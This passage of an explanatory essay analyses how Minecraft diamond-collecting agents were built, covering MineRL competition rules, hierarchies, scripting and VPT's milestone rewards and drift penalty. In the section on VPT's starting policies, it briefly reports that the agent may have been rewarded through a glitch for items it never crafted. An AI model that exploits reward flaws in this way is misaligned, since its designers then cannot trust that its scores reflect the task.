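| Diamond | Reinforcement learning, as for iron ore | 0% |

For the wooden pickaxe, the team found the most common sequence of crafting actions in the recordings and discarded every recording that didn't follow it. Sticks and the crafting table can be made in either order, and a policy trained to imitate both orders can mix them up.

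For logs and iron ore, action-aware representation learning helped the agent use the image. It trained a network to mark the parts of the image that each action changes in ways that are hard to predict, such as the block in front of the agent when it attacks. When learning to find iron ore, the agent also received rewards beyond the game's milestones. These came from a second network, which had learned to distinguish situations in the agent's successful attempts from those in its failed ones. The agent gained a point for entering a situation that looked clearly promising and lost one for entering a situation that looked clearly bad.

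Multiplying the success rates gives iron ore in about 34% of episodes and an iron pickaxe in about 4%. An agent with those rates would average roughly 114 points, so the rates probably come from the team's own tests, where the agent scored over 100. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower competition score to a change in the version of MineRL.

The furnace stage shows how much the division simplified the task. At the start of the task, an agent that chooses random actions makes almost no progress. But once the designers had isolated the furnace stage and grouped the actions that people took in it, only three groups remained. An agent choosing randomly among them succeeded 87% of the time without having learned anything about furnaces.

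### Did the division by item make the difference?

None of these papers tests its agent with only the hierarchy removed. Lin and colleagues removed three other components from JueWu-MC one at a time: the action-aware representation, the rewards from the second network, and the voting policies with their filtered recordings. The score fell each time, but all the variants kept the seven stages.

Some indirect evidence suggests that dividing the task into stages mattered a great deal. Lin and colleagues report that agents using a single standard method for the whole task scored 2.94 with SQIL, 2.40 with behavioural cloning and 2.39 with DQfD. JueWu-MC used modified versions of the same three methods, each on a stage that suited it. The comparison probably overstates the hierarchy's benefit, since the baselines ran with default settings and lacked the team's other improvements.

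In the first round of the competition, SEIHAI had agents only for trees, the wooden pickaxe and stone, and it scored 19.84. For the second round the team added agents for the stone pickaxe and iron, and the score nearly doubled to 39.55. The added agents relied on random choice and an existing stone-digging policy, so little of the gain can have come from new learning. But the organisers also retrained the second-round agent from scratch in an altered version of the game, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

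But dividing the task by item did not guarantee a high score. Guss and colleagues describe two other 2020 entries that split the task by reward. One trained ten separate networks and scored 5.16, and the other scored 2.49. Two entries that each used a single network scored higher, at 13.29 and 12.79. The team behind the 12.79 entry included Scheller and reused much of the 2019 method.

Team JBR_HSE's 2021 hierarchy divided the task by time rather than by item. The team cut each recording into equal stretches, trained an imitation policy on each, and had a reinforcement learning algorithm choose among the policies. The entry scored 10.33. According to Kanervisto and colleagues, this was better than pure imitation, but that algorithm had too little training time. The runner-up to JueWu-MC scored 22.97 with one imitation network and no hierarchy. Its designers added the current milestone reward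 to the network's input to help it tell the stages apart.

Dividing the task by item probably accounts for much of the winners' lead, but the competition results don't show how much. It helped most with crafting, where isolating a stage could leave only a few useful actions. It helped much less with the search for ore underground, where all of these agents failed.

### Was an order read off recordings free of designer knowledge?

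HDQfD and JueWu-MC are more automatic than SEIHAI because a program extracts the order of items, such as "wooden pickaxe, then stone", so nobody has to enter it by hand. But the program can extract an order only from the data its designers give it.

HDQfD extracted the order of items from inventories, and the MineRL inventory list was already short. Mao and colleagues' paper lists 18 items, compared with 371 in Minecraft's full hierarchy. Eleven of the 18 lead to the diamond, and the rest are coal, dirt, stone, torches and three kinds of axe. A program that sorts these items by when they first appear will almost certainly recover most of the chain.

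The short item list made the extraction easier and cleaner, but a carefully designed program could probably have managed without it. Given every item players picked up, including seeds, sand and meat, the program could have kept only those that appear in nearly every successful recording. This would keep logs, planks and pickaxes, which the recipes require, and remove most of the clutter. It might also keep dirt, since players can hardly avoid picking it up when they dig. The designers would then need another rule to remove dirt, or the agent would spend time collecting it.

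The recordings themselves were a larger source of knowledge. They came from people who had been given the goal and mostly knew how to reach it. The organisers also recorded some of the steps as separate tasks, including chopping trees and making an iron pickaxe. According to *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019), the organisers designed their data collection to capture Minecraft's hierarchies "both explicitly and implicitly". HDQfD's designers didn't have to write down the order of the steps, because the players had demonstrated it.

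Extracting the sequence of items also took some judgement. When players get items in different orders, their recordings form a branching graph, which a pipeline has to reduce to one sequence. Skrynnik and colleagues say this can take "various heuristics", and their edited chain did much better than the automatic one.

JueWu-MC depended more directly on the designer's list. It identified skills from the nonzero rewards in the recordings, which the organisers had placed at the twelve milestones. With a diamond-only reward, it would have found a single skill, getting a diamond, and the agent would have had no stages. HDQfD's procedure would still have worked, because it used items rather than rewards. JueWu-MC used rewards because the organisers had hidden the item names, which made the milestone rewards the easiest way to tell what a player had just obtained.

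The designers of all three pipelines also knew that dividing the task this way helps in Minecraft. Guss and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the names of items and actions couldn't remove this knowledge, which showed in the teams' choice of hierarchical methods. They suggested requiring entries to train in a second environment as well, but the 2021 competition stayed with Minecraft.

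## How far could scripts replace learning, and what did the rules forbid?

A programmer who knows Minecraft can write most of a diamond-collecting agent by hand, because the recipes never change and ObtainDiamond's abstract crafting actions reduce each one to a single command. The MineRL organisers banned hand-written behaviour in 2019 and 2020, then allowed it in one track of the 2021 competition. Agents in that track were the first in the three competitions to collect diamonds.

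### What teams could add in 2019

In their proposal for the 2019 competition, Guss and colleagues required every entry to train a machine learning model and banned manually specified policies from any part of it. The official rules, which a participant copied into Agost's forum thread *Competition rules*, also barred teams from relying "heavily" on human domain knowledge. Teams could not write their own rewards for particular situations, such as a bonus for approaching tree-like objects, but they could reward an agent for reaching situations it hadn't seen before. They could use a hierarchy of policies only if the agent learned when to switch between them, so a line of code that started the stone-mining policy once the inventory held a wooden pickaxe would have been banned.

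The organisers settled harder cases on the competition forum. In the thread *What is considered an internal reward?*, jonchuang asked whether a team could penalise an agent for dying, and the organiser Brandon Houghton said no. Houghton added that every reward in ObtainDiamond is positive, so an agent that dies early already loses whatever it might have earned later. Teams could rescale the rewards or set some to zero, provided that the change didn't depend on the agent's situation. Even a number computed from the human recordings could count as hard-coding if a team used it to fix a policy or a controller. HDQfD took its subgoals and their quantities from a recording, which seems close to breaking this rule, but the organisers still ranked it first in 2019.

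The rules were much looser about actions. According to Milani and colleagues, all of the top nine teams reduced the set of actions their agents could choose from. CraftRL's *MineRL Competition 2019* describes how the fourth-placed team went further. The team trained a tree-chopping policy and offered it to a learned controller alongside other ready-made behaviours, such as crafting a wooden pickaxe and digging down. Each attack command from the policy made the agent attack 35 times in a row.

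That one command contains a lot of designer knowledge. A log requires 60 attacks in a row, and Baker and colleagues' random policy had a (1/2)^60 chance of making them. If each choice lasts for 35 attacks, two choices are enough, and the chance rises to 1/4.

Milani and colleagues found the ban on domain knowledge hard to enforce. A program can count training steps, but a committee had to read the code to find hand-written behaviour, which took more hours than the organisers expected. The organisers also retrained the finalists' agents in a version of the game with different textures and altered actions, to catch agents that depended on those details. Teams still put a lot of effort into shaping the actions, so the organisers decided to remove the labels.

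### Hiding the names in 2020

The 2020 rules dropped the word "heavily". AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2020*, the rules page on the competition's host platform, banned any use of human domain knowledge and any action composed by hand, even walking forward for two seconds. CraftRL's 35-attack command would therefore no longer have been allowed.

The organisers also disguised the actions and the inventory. Guss and colleagues trained a pair of neural networks for this. An encoder g turned each action or inventory reading into 64 numbers between −1 and 1, and a decoder f turned the numbers back. They trained the pair to minimise

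L = E[d(f(g(y)), y) + H(g(y), Z)] + E[H(f(z), X)]

Here y is a random item from the original space X, such as an action, and z is a random point in the box Z of allowed 64-number vectors. The function d measures the distance between an original item and its decoded version. H is a penalty that is zero inside the allowed space and grows with distance outside it. The first part of the formula ensures that encoding loses no information, and the last part ensures that any vector an agent outputs will decode to a valid action. The networks reached an error of at most 10⁻¹², so they preserved practically all the information and hid only its meaning. The organisers changed the encoding for the final round, which made it useless to work out by hand which vector crafts a pickaxe.

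Algorithms that choose from a short list of actions couldn't use these vectors directly. MineRL's *K-means exploration*, an official tutorial, showed teams how to build such a list from the human recordings. K-means clustering sorts the recorded action vectors into a chosen number of groups, and the centre of each group then serves as one available action. One 2020 team used 120 groups and another used 150. With too few groups, rare but important actions disappear from the list. After the competition, karolisram (2021) reported in *Obfuscated actions + KMeans analysis* that some agents had been left with no action for looking up.

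The organisers did not disguise the images, because they wanted agents to learn from pixels. They also left the milestone rewards undisguised, and the running total shows almost exactly which items an agent has obtained. A total of 19 means that it has just made a wooden pickaxe, and 163 means that it has iron ore. The only ambiguity is within two pairs of items that carry equal rewards. When michael-tanaka asked in *Division of datasets based on reward* about splitting the recordings at the rewards, the organisers replied that teams could use reward when learning from human play. One 2020 team, MajiManji, converted the cumulative reward directly into a label for the current subtask.

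The rules limited the knowledge that teams could add, but not what the organisers had already supplied. A team could not write a reward for approaching a tree, but every agent trained on the organisers' hand-written list of twelve items, each with its own reward value.

Scores fell sharply after the change. The top nine teams averaged 25.84 in the 2019 final and 16.42 in the 2020 final, counting teams that scored nothing as zeros. The 2020 average includes 72.51 points from the original winner, which the organisers later disqualified. Without that entry, the average is about 8.4. Guss and colleagues wrote that the disguise had "completely prevented" teams from shaping actions and engineering features. The disqualification shows that the organisers still had to check code by hand, but it doesn't refute their claim, since the team may have broken a different rule.

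### What a mostly scripted agent did

In 2021 the organisers split the competition into a Research track and an Intro track. The Research track kept the disguised actions, the limit of 8 million steps and the ban on hand-written behaviour. Intro teams could pursue the diamond "by any means necessary", as AIcrowd put it. They had readable item and action names and could train for as long as they liked on any hardware. AIcrowd's *challenge rules* still barred them from extracting extra information from the simulator, and the organisers tested their agents in worlds the teams hadn't seen.

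The simplest script is a list of button presses, one for each twentieth of a second. *Create a Bot to Find Diamonds in Minecraft* (2022), a tutorial built on the organisers' starter code, runs such a list in a fixed world, and the agent chops down a whole tree. This works because the programmer knows where the tree is, so the same presses would probably miss the trees in a new world.

For this reason, many of the hand-built designs used a learned policy to chop trees. One of the starter agents in AIcrowd's *Notebooks* was fully scripted, while another combined a tree-chopper trained by behavioural cloning with a script for the rest. Team X3, which won the Research track with JueWu-MC, divided the work similarly in its Intro entry. It trained a tree-chopping policy with SQIL, the imitation-based method that JueWu-MC also used to gather logs. For every other stage it wrote a *behaviour tree*,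 a program that checks a fixed set of conditions and runs the matching routine.

The recipes largely determine what a program of this kind has to do:

1. Run the learned tree-chopper until the inventory holds enough logs for the recipes and for fuel.
2. Craft planks, sticks and a crafting table, put the table down, and make a wooden pickaxe.
3. Look straight down and dig until the inventory holds 11 cobblestones.
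4. Make a stone pickaxe and a furnace at a crafting table.
5. Dig through the rock in a set pattern until the agent has three pieces of iron ore.
6. Smelt the ore and make an iron pickaxe.
7. Keep digging at the depth where diamonds occur.

A programmer can write every step after the first as fixed code. X3 made this easier by defining larger commands, which Kanervisto and colleagues list in their competition report. One attacked until the inventory changed or a time limit ran out, so the code didn't need to specify how long each block takes to break. Another returned the camera to a standard angle, which gave the next routine a known starting point. A third cleared a nearby vein of ore. The team also wrote a detector that recognised certain blocks by colour and helped the agent avoid death. The Research track's rules would have banned this detector, and new textures could have made it fail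 anyway.

### Scores and diamonds in 2021

Several teams entered both tracks, which gives a rough idea of how much the restrictions mattered. The table shows the six teams that reached the top ten in both the Intro track and the first round of the Research track. The last column covers only those that also made the top ten in the Research final.

| Team | Intro track | Research track, first round | Research track, final |
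|---|---|---|---|
| WinOrGoHome | 645.55 | 10.55 | 22.97 |
| X3 | 442.38 | 68.12 | 76.97 |
| zhongguodui | 349.97 | 11.08 | 8.84 |
| MCAgent | 323.82 | 17.70 | – |
| xianyu | 79.06 | 16.71 | – |
| PA-P | 69.50 | 54.94 | – |

No Research entry got a diamond. WinOrGoHome's best Intro agent got 21 diamonds in 100 episodes. X3's agent got a diamond in about 10% of its runs and an iron pickaxe in 70%. X3's rates probably come from the team's own tests, because they would give an average of at least 485 points, more than its official score.

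X3 scored nearly six times as much with a mostly scripted agent as with a learned one. But the highest score in the Intro track went to WinOrGoHome, which trained a single policy to do the whole task using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

That agent still relied heavily on its designers. The team gave it 20 hand-picked actions and sometimes used their knowledge of Minecraft to block some of them. Its input included how many of each item it was holding and how many it had collected over the whole episode. The team also replaced the standard milestone reward with a more elaborate one that reflected how the items depend on each other. Training took 2.5 billion frames, which is about four years of play and more than 300 times the Research track's limit. MineRL runs at no more than 300 steps a second, so a single copy of the game would have needed at least 96 days to generate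 those frames.

The score also shows that this agent usually failed to get a diamond even after making an iron pickaxe. The 21 diamond episodes account for 330 of its 646 points. To earn the rest, it must have made an iron pickaxe in 34 to 57 of the other 79 episodes. It therefore got a diamond in about 27% to 38% of the episodes in which it made the pickaxe.

The two tracks differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of scripting. Intro teams could write code, read the item names, design their own rewards and train for longer. Freedom from the rules also seems not to have been enough by itself, since the PA-P team gained only about 15 points from it.

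Kanervisto and colleagues concluded that simple engineering for a specific game can produce stronger agents than general methods. They divided tasks between code and learning much as X3 had. Crafting takes a single if-then statement once the agent has the ingredients. Chopping a tree requires finding one and walking to it, which is hard to program, and learning worked better for this. They noted a similar result in the NetHack Challenge, another video game competition, where hand-written agents clearly beat learned ones.

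### How much each trick added

Competition entries combine many design choices. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (Kanervisto, Scheller and colleagues, 2021) tested some common ones by adding them to the same basic DQN agent. In ObtainDiamond, the agent saw the image, its inventory and the item in its hand, and chose from a simplified set of actions every eight frames. It had no human recordings to learn from.

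The team added three tricks:

- *Reward shaping* paid the agent for every copy of an item it needed, up to the required amount, and not just for the first.
- *A manual hierarchy* gave each intermediate item its own learning agent.
- *Scripted actions* replaced the learning agents for crafted items with fixed sequences of commands.

Each version went through five separate training runs, followed by 200 test episodes per run.

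| Agent | Average score | Average score of the best run | Highest score in one episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN alone | 3.8 ± 1.0 | 5.4 | 35 |
| With reward shaping and hierarchy | 4.5 ± 0.7 | 5.4 | 99 |
| With reward shaping, hierarchy and scripts | 33.5 ± 5.6 | 41.4 | 547 |

Reward shaping and the hierarchy together raised the average score by 0.7 points, which could be chance given how much the runs varied. The best run scored the same with or without them. In at least one episode, they helped the agent get as far as a stone pickaxe and a furnace instead of stopping at cobblestone. Adding the scripts raised the average by another 29 points, or 98% of the total gain, and in at least one episode the agent got as far as an iron pickaxe.

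The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of each trick, because the team never tested reward shaping without the hierarchy in Minecraft, or the scripts without the other two. The scripts may have worked so well because the hierarchy called them at the right moment. A hierarchy may also help little if one of its agents can't learn to make a wooden pickaxe, because every later agent then gets almost no practice. Even plain DQN received the standard milestone rewards, so the results don't show how much those rewards helped.

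Still, 33.5 points is not far below the 40.80 that Scheller's team scored in the 2019 competition with an agent that first learned from human recordings. The comparison is loose because the two agents were trained differently and followed different rules, but it suggests that a few lines of crafting code can partly replace a large collection of human play.

Kanervisto and colleagues ran similar tests in two other games, and the value of a hierarchy varied widely. In the shooting game Doom, they split the agent into one part for moving and another for fighting. They also gave small rewards for hits and pick-ups, and forced the agent to shoot during training whenever an enemy was in the crosshairs. Together, these changes raised the average score from less than one to about three. In a football game, they trained separate agents for play with and without the ball, but this did not raise the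 average score. They suggest that each agent had too little experience to learn from. Gradually making the opponent harder was the only trick that helped in that game.

### The case for strict rules and what they cost

Scripts work well, but Guss and colleagues argued for banning them because the value of a solution depends on the problem. A self-driving system that works only on roads is useful because people need to drive on roads. Nobody needs a program that collects diamonds in a video game, so the competition is worthwhile only if the methods carry over to other problems. They also worried that an annual competition rewards teams for accumulating knowledge of the game and leaves less room for new algorithms. Their limits on training were meant, for a related reason, to stop teams from winning with more computing power.

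The argument is sound within limits, but the milestone rewards weaken it, because an algorithm that does well with twelve well-placed rewards may do badly on a problem for which nobody has written a list of milestones.

According to Kanervisto and colleagues' report on the 2021 competition, the strict rules had also limited active participation to people highly skilled in reinforcement learning, and newcomers had found it too difficult to get started in earlier years. The organizers introduced the Intro track, along with tutorials and notebooks that ran in a browser, to bring in more people.

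| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 47 | 95 | 59 |
| Individual participants | 1,115 | 707 | 468 |
| Submissions | 662 | 490 | 1,190 |
| Non-zero scores before the final, all tracks | 38 | 36 | 55 |
| Non-zero scores before the final, strict rules only | 38 | 36 | 36 |
| New members of the chat server | 445 | 160 | 955 |

The organisers took the rise in submissions and chat activity as a sign that the Intro track had worked, though some of the new chat members had joined for a sister competition. The number of individual participants fell for the second year running. The number of non-zero scores under the strict rules stayed at 36, so the Intro track seems to have brought in new entries without helping more people score on the harder track. The 2020 figures are also hard to interpret, because Guss and colleagues blamed the pandemic for part of that year's drop in submissions.

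Kanervisto and colleagues recommended that other competitions add an easier track alongside the difficult one, and encourage people to move up by offering larger prizes on the difficult track or closing the easier one sooner. A year later, newcomers had a much stronger starting point in minerllabs' *NeurIPS 2022*, a kit for an introductory track where the goal was a diamond shovel. Its starter agent already got a diamond about 10% of the time.

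## What did VPT's rewards add to what it learned from videos?

The agents in the MineRL competitions crafted with single commands and could read their inventories directly. OpenAI's VPT received only a 128-by-128-pixel image and played with a mouse and keyboard, so it had to learn almost everything about items from videos of people playing or from its rewards. After training on both, it got a diamond in almost 20% of ten-minute episodes. In the tests that Baker and colleagues ran, neither the videos nor the rewards were enough alone. They never tried training on videos and then rewarding only the diamond, which would best show how much the list of rewarded items mattered.

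### Three phases of training

An agent can't simply imitate online videos, because they show the screen but not the keys the player pressed. Baker and colleagues therefore paid contractors to play Minecraft while a program recorded their keypresses and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an *inverse dynamics model*, which infers what the player did at a given moment from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the result of the action. The model identified 90.6% of keypresses correctly in recordings it hadn't trained on.

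The team then collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the web and kept about 70,000 hours of ordinary survival play without logos or other overlays. The inverse dynamics model labelled every frame with an action. (Later projects trained agents on the contractors' recordings directly.)

In the first phase of training, a network learned to predict these labels by behavioural cloning. It minimised the sum of

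−log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

over the videos, where aₜ is the labelled action at step t and o₁ to oₜ are the frames up to that point. If the network gives the player's action a probability of 50%, the step adds 0.69 to the sum. At 1%, it adds 4.6. Baker and colleagues call the result the *foundation model*. It learned to chop trees and make planks, but it made an average of only 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors, and it got no further along the item chain.

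The second phase continued the cloning on about 3,000 hours taken from the same videos. A program searched the titles and descriptions for phrases such as "episode 1" and "new world", and kept the first five minutes of each match. The resulting *early-game model* made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as the foundation model and 6.1 times as many planks, but it showed no new skills. The selection reflected the designers' knowledge that players make their basic tools in the first few minutes of a new world, even though it didn't specify any items.

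A different set of recordings gave better results at this stage. The team had asked contractors to build a simple house in ten minutes, and many began by making wooden and stone tools. After training on about 420 hours of these recordings, the model made 213 times as many crafting tables as the foundation model and learned to make stone tools.

In the third phase, reinforcement learning, a smaller version of the model with about 248 million parameters played roughly 1.4 million ten-minute episodes. That is about 233,000 hours, more than three times the length of all the videos. If the agent died, it lost its items and continued from near its starting point.

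### How the team built the reward

The goal in this phase was a diamond pickaxe. OpenAI's announcement of VPT says that the team rewarded the agent for each item in the sequence "to make this task tractable". The paper's abstract doesn't mention these rewards, although an appendix explains how the team chose them:

1. Start with the diamond pickaxe and work backwards. It requires three diamonds and two sticks, the diamonds require an iron pickaxe, and so on down to logs.
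2. Add things that a human player would find useful, namely coal, torches and some spare logs.
3. Assign each item a base reward according to its tier: 1 for wood and stone, 2 for coal and torches, 4 for iron, and 8 for diamond.
4. Divide the base reward by the number of copies a player is likely to need, and pay the agent for each copy up to that number.

The last two columns below are calculated from the team's figures.

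| Item | Copies rewarded | Reward per copy | Reward for all copies | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 8 | 1/8 | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | 20 | 1/20 | 1 | 2 |
| Stick | 16 | 1/16 | 1 | 3 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Cobblestone | 11 | 1/11 | 1 | 6 |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Furnace | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Coal | 5 | 2/5 | 2 | 10 |
| Torch | 16 | 1/8 | 2 | 12 |
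| Iron ore | 3 | 4/3 | 4 | 16 |
| Iron ingot | 3 | 4/3 | 4 | 20 |
| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| Diamond | No limit (3 counted here) | 8/3 | 8 | 32 |
| Diamond pickaxe | No limit (1 counted here) | 8 | 8 | 40 |

One complete chain is worth 40 points, and 24 of them come before the first diamond. That diamond adds 2.67 points, less than the 4 points for an iron pickaxe, but in MineRL's rewards a diamond is worth four times as much as an iron pickaxe.

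Dividing rewards by quantity keeps bulk items from dominating the total. If every plank earned a full point, 20 planks would be worth 20 times as much as a crafting table, and the agent might keep making planks instead of using them.

This list is also more informative than MineRL's because it rewards each of the eleven cobblestones VPT needed, rather than only the first. Some other entries were less useful. Baker and colleagues report that the trained agent rarely collected the spare logs, placed torches or burned coal as fuel.

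Even with all these entries, the agent could go a long time without a reward. People often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe. At VPT's discount factor of 0.999, a reward 10,000 actions away keeps about 0.005% of its value. The rewards could also mislead the agent, for instance by making it worthwhile to leave the crafting table behind.

### The penalty for drifting from the pretrained policy

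VPT was at risk of the same catastrophic forgetting as Scheller's agent in the 2019 competition. For example, the foundation model was trained on videos of people smelting iron, so it may have had some tendency to do the same. But training updates for collecting logs could erase that tendency long before the agent had any ore to smelt.

Baker and colleagues countered this with a penalty for moving away from the policy that the agent had learned from people. They kept a frozen copy of that policy, π_pt, and added this term to the training loss of the new policy, π_θ:

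L = ρ · KL(π_pt, π_θ)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much two probability distributions differ. For a single situation s, it is the sum over all actions a of

π_pt(a | s) · log[π_pt(a | s) / π_θ(a | s)]

A made-up example shows why this protects rare skills. Suppose the frozen policy puts ore in a furnace 5% of the time. If the new policy does it 4% of the time, the divergence is about 0.001. If the new policy does it only 0.1% of the time, the divergence is about 0.15, more than 100 times as large. The penalty is therefore much larger for nearly abandoning a skill than for using it slightly less often.

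The penalty also changed how the agent explored. Reinforcement learning algorithms often include a bonus for acting unpredictably, so that an agent with no better information tries things at random. Random keypresses are almost useless in Minecraft, as the odds of chopping down a log showed. VPT replaced that bonus with the penalty, so when the agent estimated that its options were equally valuable, it would tend to do what people do.

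The coefficient ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent couldn't improve its reward if ρ was too high, and its skills weren't protected if ρ was too low. The team started at 0.2 and multiplied the coefficient by 0.9995 after every round of training. By the end of training, after about 4,000 rounds, it would have fallen to around 0.027.

Other researchers have found the same trade-off. In *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023), agents built from VPT learned to collect one item at a time, and the penalty proved important even though training left most of the network unchanged. *MrSteve* (2024) trained VPT to walk to a chosen place. On river terrain, the agent succeeded in 13% of attempts with no penalty, 87% with a penalty coefficient of 0.0001, and 7% with a coefficient of 0.01.

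The penalty works only if the original policy is worth staying close to. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, tested it on NetHack, a dungeon game, with a policy that was cloned from a scripted player and scored about 5,000 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the policy worse, while adding a penalty like VPT's raised its score to about 10,000. The same penalty failed in another video game and in a robot-arm task. In both, the original policy had trained only on the later stages, so the penalty kept the agent close to behaviour that was useless at the start. VPT was closer to the NetHack case, since its videos included the start of the game and its second phase concentrated on that part.

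### What the agent learned from each starting point

Baker and colleagues compared four reinforcement learning runs, all with the same milestone rewards.

| Starting policy | Drift penalty | Average reward | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | Almost 0 | Occasional sticks, no reliable log collection |
| Foundation model | Yes | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces, but no ingots |
| Early-game model | Yes | About 25 | Diamond pickaxes |
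| Early-game model | No | At most 4 (calculated) | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

On their own, the item rewards taught the randomly initialised agent little. It sometimes got a stick, worth a sixteenth of a point, by breaking leaves, but it never learned to collect logs reliably.

Starting from the foundation model made a large difference. An agent that never makes an ingot can earn at most 16 points, including 4 for coal and torches, and this agent averaged 13. It then got stuck at smelting. Baker and colleagues think the foundation model was too unlikely to smelt iron even when it had everything it needed. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports another suspected cause, a glitch that rewarded the agent for items it hadn't really crafted.

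The run from the early-game model got past this point. By the end, the agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players trying for a diamond pickaxe got the same three items within ten minutes in 57%, 15% and 12% of their attempts. The agent found diamonds about as often as people did, but it turned them into a pickaxe about one time in eight, compared with four times in five for people.

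The average reward was 25, one point more than an agent can earn before its first diamond, even though about 80% of episodes didn't include a diamond. Episodes with diamonds raised the average because the reward for diamonds had no limit. Episodes without an iron pickaxe normally earn no more than 20 points, so if 80% of episodes included the pickaxe, the items before the diamond could contribute at most 23.2 points on average. The remaining 1.8 points must have come from the 20% of episodes with diamonds, an average of about 9 points in each. Three diamonds and an occasional diamond pickaxe would account for that. This is only a rough estimate because the reported figures are rounded.

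Without the drift penalty, the agent stopped improving after about 100,000 episodes. It could get only the four items that the early-game model could already make before any reinforcement learning. Milestone rewards and video training together therefore weren't enough to get it any further. This run also used a lower learning rate, so the missing penalty may not explain the whole difference. But the team had chosen that rate as the best of five, and at the standard rate the agent didn't even learn to collect logs.

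#### A preliminary run without tiers

Before the main experiments, the team trained agents with a flatter reward that gave one point for the full quantity of each item. The three iron items made up 3 of the 13 points available before a diamond (23%), compared with 12 of 24 (50%) in the final version.

The early-game agent in this preliminary experiment showed only signs of smelting iron, whereas the later one regularly made iron pickaxes. The higher rewards for iron may have helped, but the team also halved the initial drift penalty and cut the learning rate to a third of its earlier value, so we can't tell which change mattered. The flatter reward still covered every item, so the run doesn't show how an agent would do without the reward list.

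The experiment was meant to choose a starting point for the main run. The model that had learned from house-building could already make stone tools and did better at first, but the early-game model overtook it after about 800,000 episodes. In this pair of runs, better skills at the start of reinforcement learning did not lead to a better final agent.

#### One run for each result

Each result comes from a single training run. Baker and colleagues cite the cost, and argue that deep learning tends to vary little between runs. That argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, where a few lucky discoveries early on can matter a lot. In Kanervisto's tests of scripted agents, the best of five runs scored about a quarter more than the average. Variation of that size couldn't explain the difference between an agent that rarely gets a log and one that usually makes an iron pickaxe, but it could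 easily explain why one of the two preliminary agents finished slightly ahead of the other.

### What the agent lost

Reinforcement learning also made VPT's behaviour much narrower. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretability in Action* that the finished agent followed nearly the same routine in every episode. It went to the nearest tree, chopped four logs and then worked through the remaining items. When it made a diamond pickaxe, it took between three and ten minutes, although its memory covered only the last 6.4 seconds.

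The foundation model had done many other things, such as swimming, hunting and exploring villages. According to *GROOT* (2023), a paper on an agent that follows instructions given as video clips, the rewarded version of VPT lost most abilities that weren't useful for getting diamonds. It started by looking for trees wherever the researchers placed it. The early-game model did better on tasks that required exploration.

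*GROOT* credits the diamonds to "carefully designed reward shaping", but also says that this version of VPT gets them "entirely from scratch". "From scratch" must mean that the agent starts each episode with an empty inventory, because its training started with 70,000 hours of human play and a list of fifteen items.

### Would a reward for the diamond alone have been enough?

With milestone rewards but no videos, VPT's agent learned almost nothing. This result is specific to VPT's controls and algorithm, since Hafner and colleagues' DreamerV3 learned from milestones without any human data. DreamerV3 chose from a flat list of actions that included crafting commands, which made the early items far easier to get by chance.

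When trained on videos without rewards, VPT got only the first few items on the way to a diamond. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), the paper on the Dreamer 4 agent, gives results over 1,000 episodes for two versions of VPT trained this way, the pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model did better, getting logs in 84% of episodes, planks in 65% and a crafting table in 5%. Neither model made a wooden pickaxe or found a diamond in any episode.

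The milestone rewards, combined with the drift penalty, took the agent from crafting tables to diamonds, but it is unclear whether the agent needed a reward for every milestone. Baker and colleagues report no test of a diamond-only reward on a pretrained model, but it probably would have failed. Until the agent found its first diamond, the drift penalty would have been the main influence on its policy and would have kept that policy close to where it started.

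An agent could still find a diamond by luck. Zero successes in 1,000 episodes are compatible with a rate such as 1 in 100,000, which would give about 14 diamonds over 1.4 million episodes. But even that rate looks optimistic, because the agent trained from the foundation model had rewards at every step and a similar amount of practice, and it still didn't learn to smelt iron. An agent without those rewards would have had far fewer chances to try. The early-game model might have done better, though it also couldn't make a pickaxe at the start.

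A later experiment gives some indirect evidence. *Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) started with agents that had learned by imitation and compared a reward for success alone with more detailed rewards written by GPT-4. In one task, the agent began deep underground with an iron pickaxe and had to find diamond ore. The detailed rewards, which also penalised it for getting near lava, worked significantly better. The agent already had every item it needed, so this task was much easier than starting with an empty inventory and being rewarded only for getting a diamond. If rewarding only success was a handicap in the easier task, it would probably be a far greater one in the full task.

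The organisers of the 2022 MineRL competition kept milestone rewards after VPT's release. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023), a report on the competition, notes that one of the VPT models could already get diamonds in 20% of attempts. The introductory track still rewarded agents for each new stage of crafting, and added 2,048 points for a diamond shovel.

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Mirror, an agent guided by generated videos instead of rewards. It has the same kind of mouse-and-keyboard controls as VPT. One network generates a short video of what should happen next, and another learns by trial and error which actions make it happen. Mirror, which also used no recordings of human actions, made an iron pickaxe in 15.6% of hour-long episodes but found no diamonds. It still depended on an item list, because a hand-written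 program checked its inventory and gave the video network the next item to aim for.

Mirror did get diamonds when the team replaced the generated videos with footage of an expert, VPT after reinforcement learning, playing ahead in a copy of the game. Mirror received no rewards in this test, but the agent it followed had learned the route to diamonds from Baker and colleagues' milestone rewards.

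## Did agents pursue the diamond or the rewards along the way?

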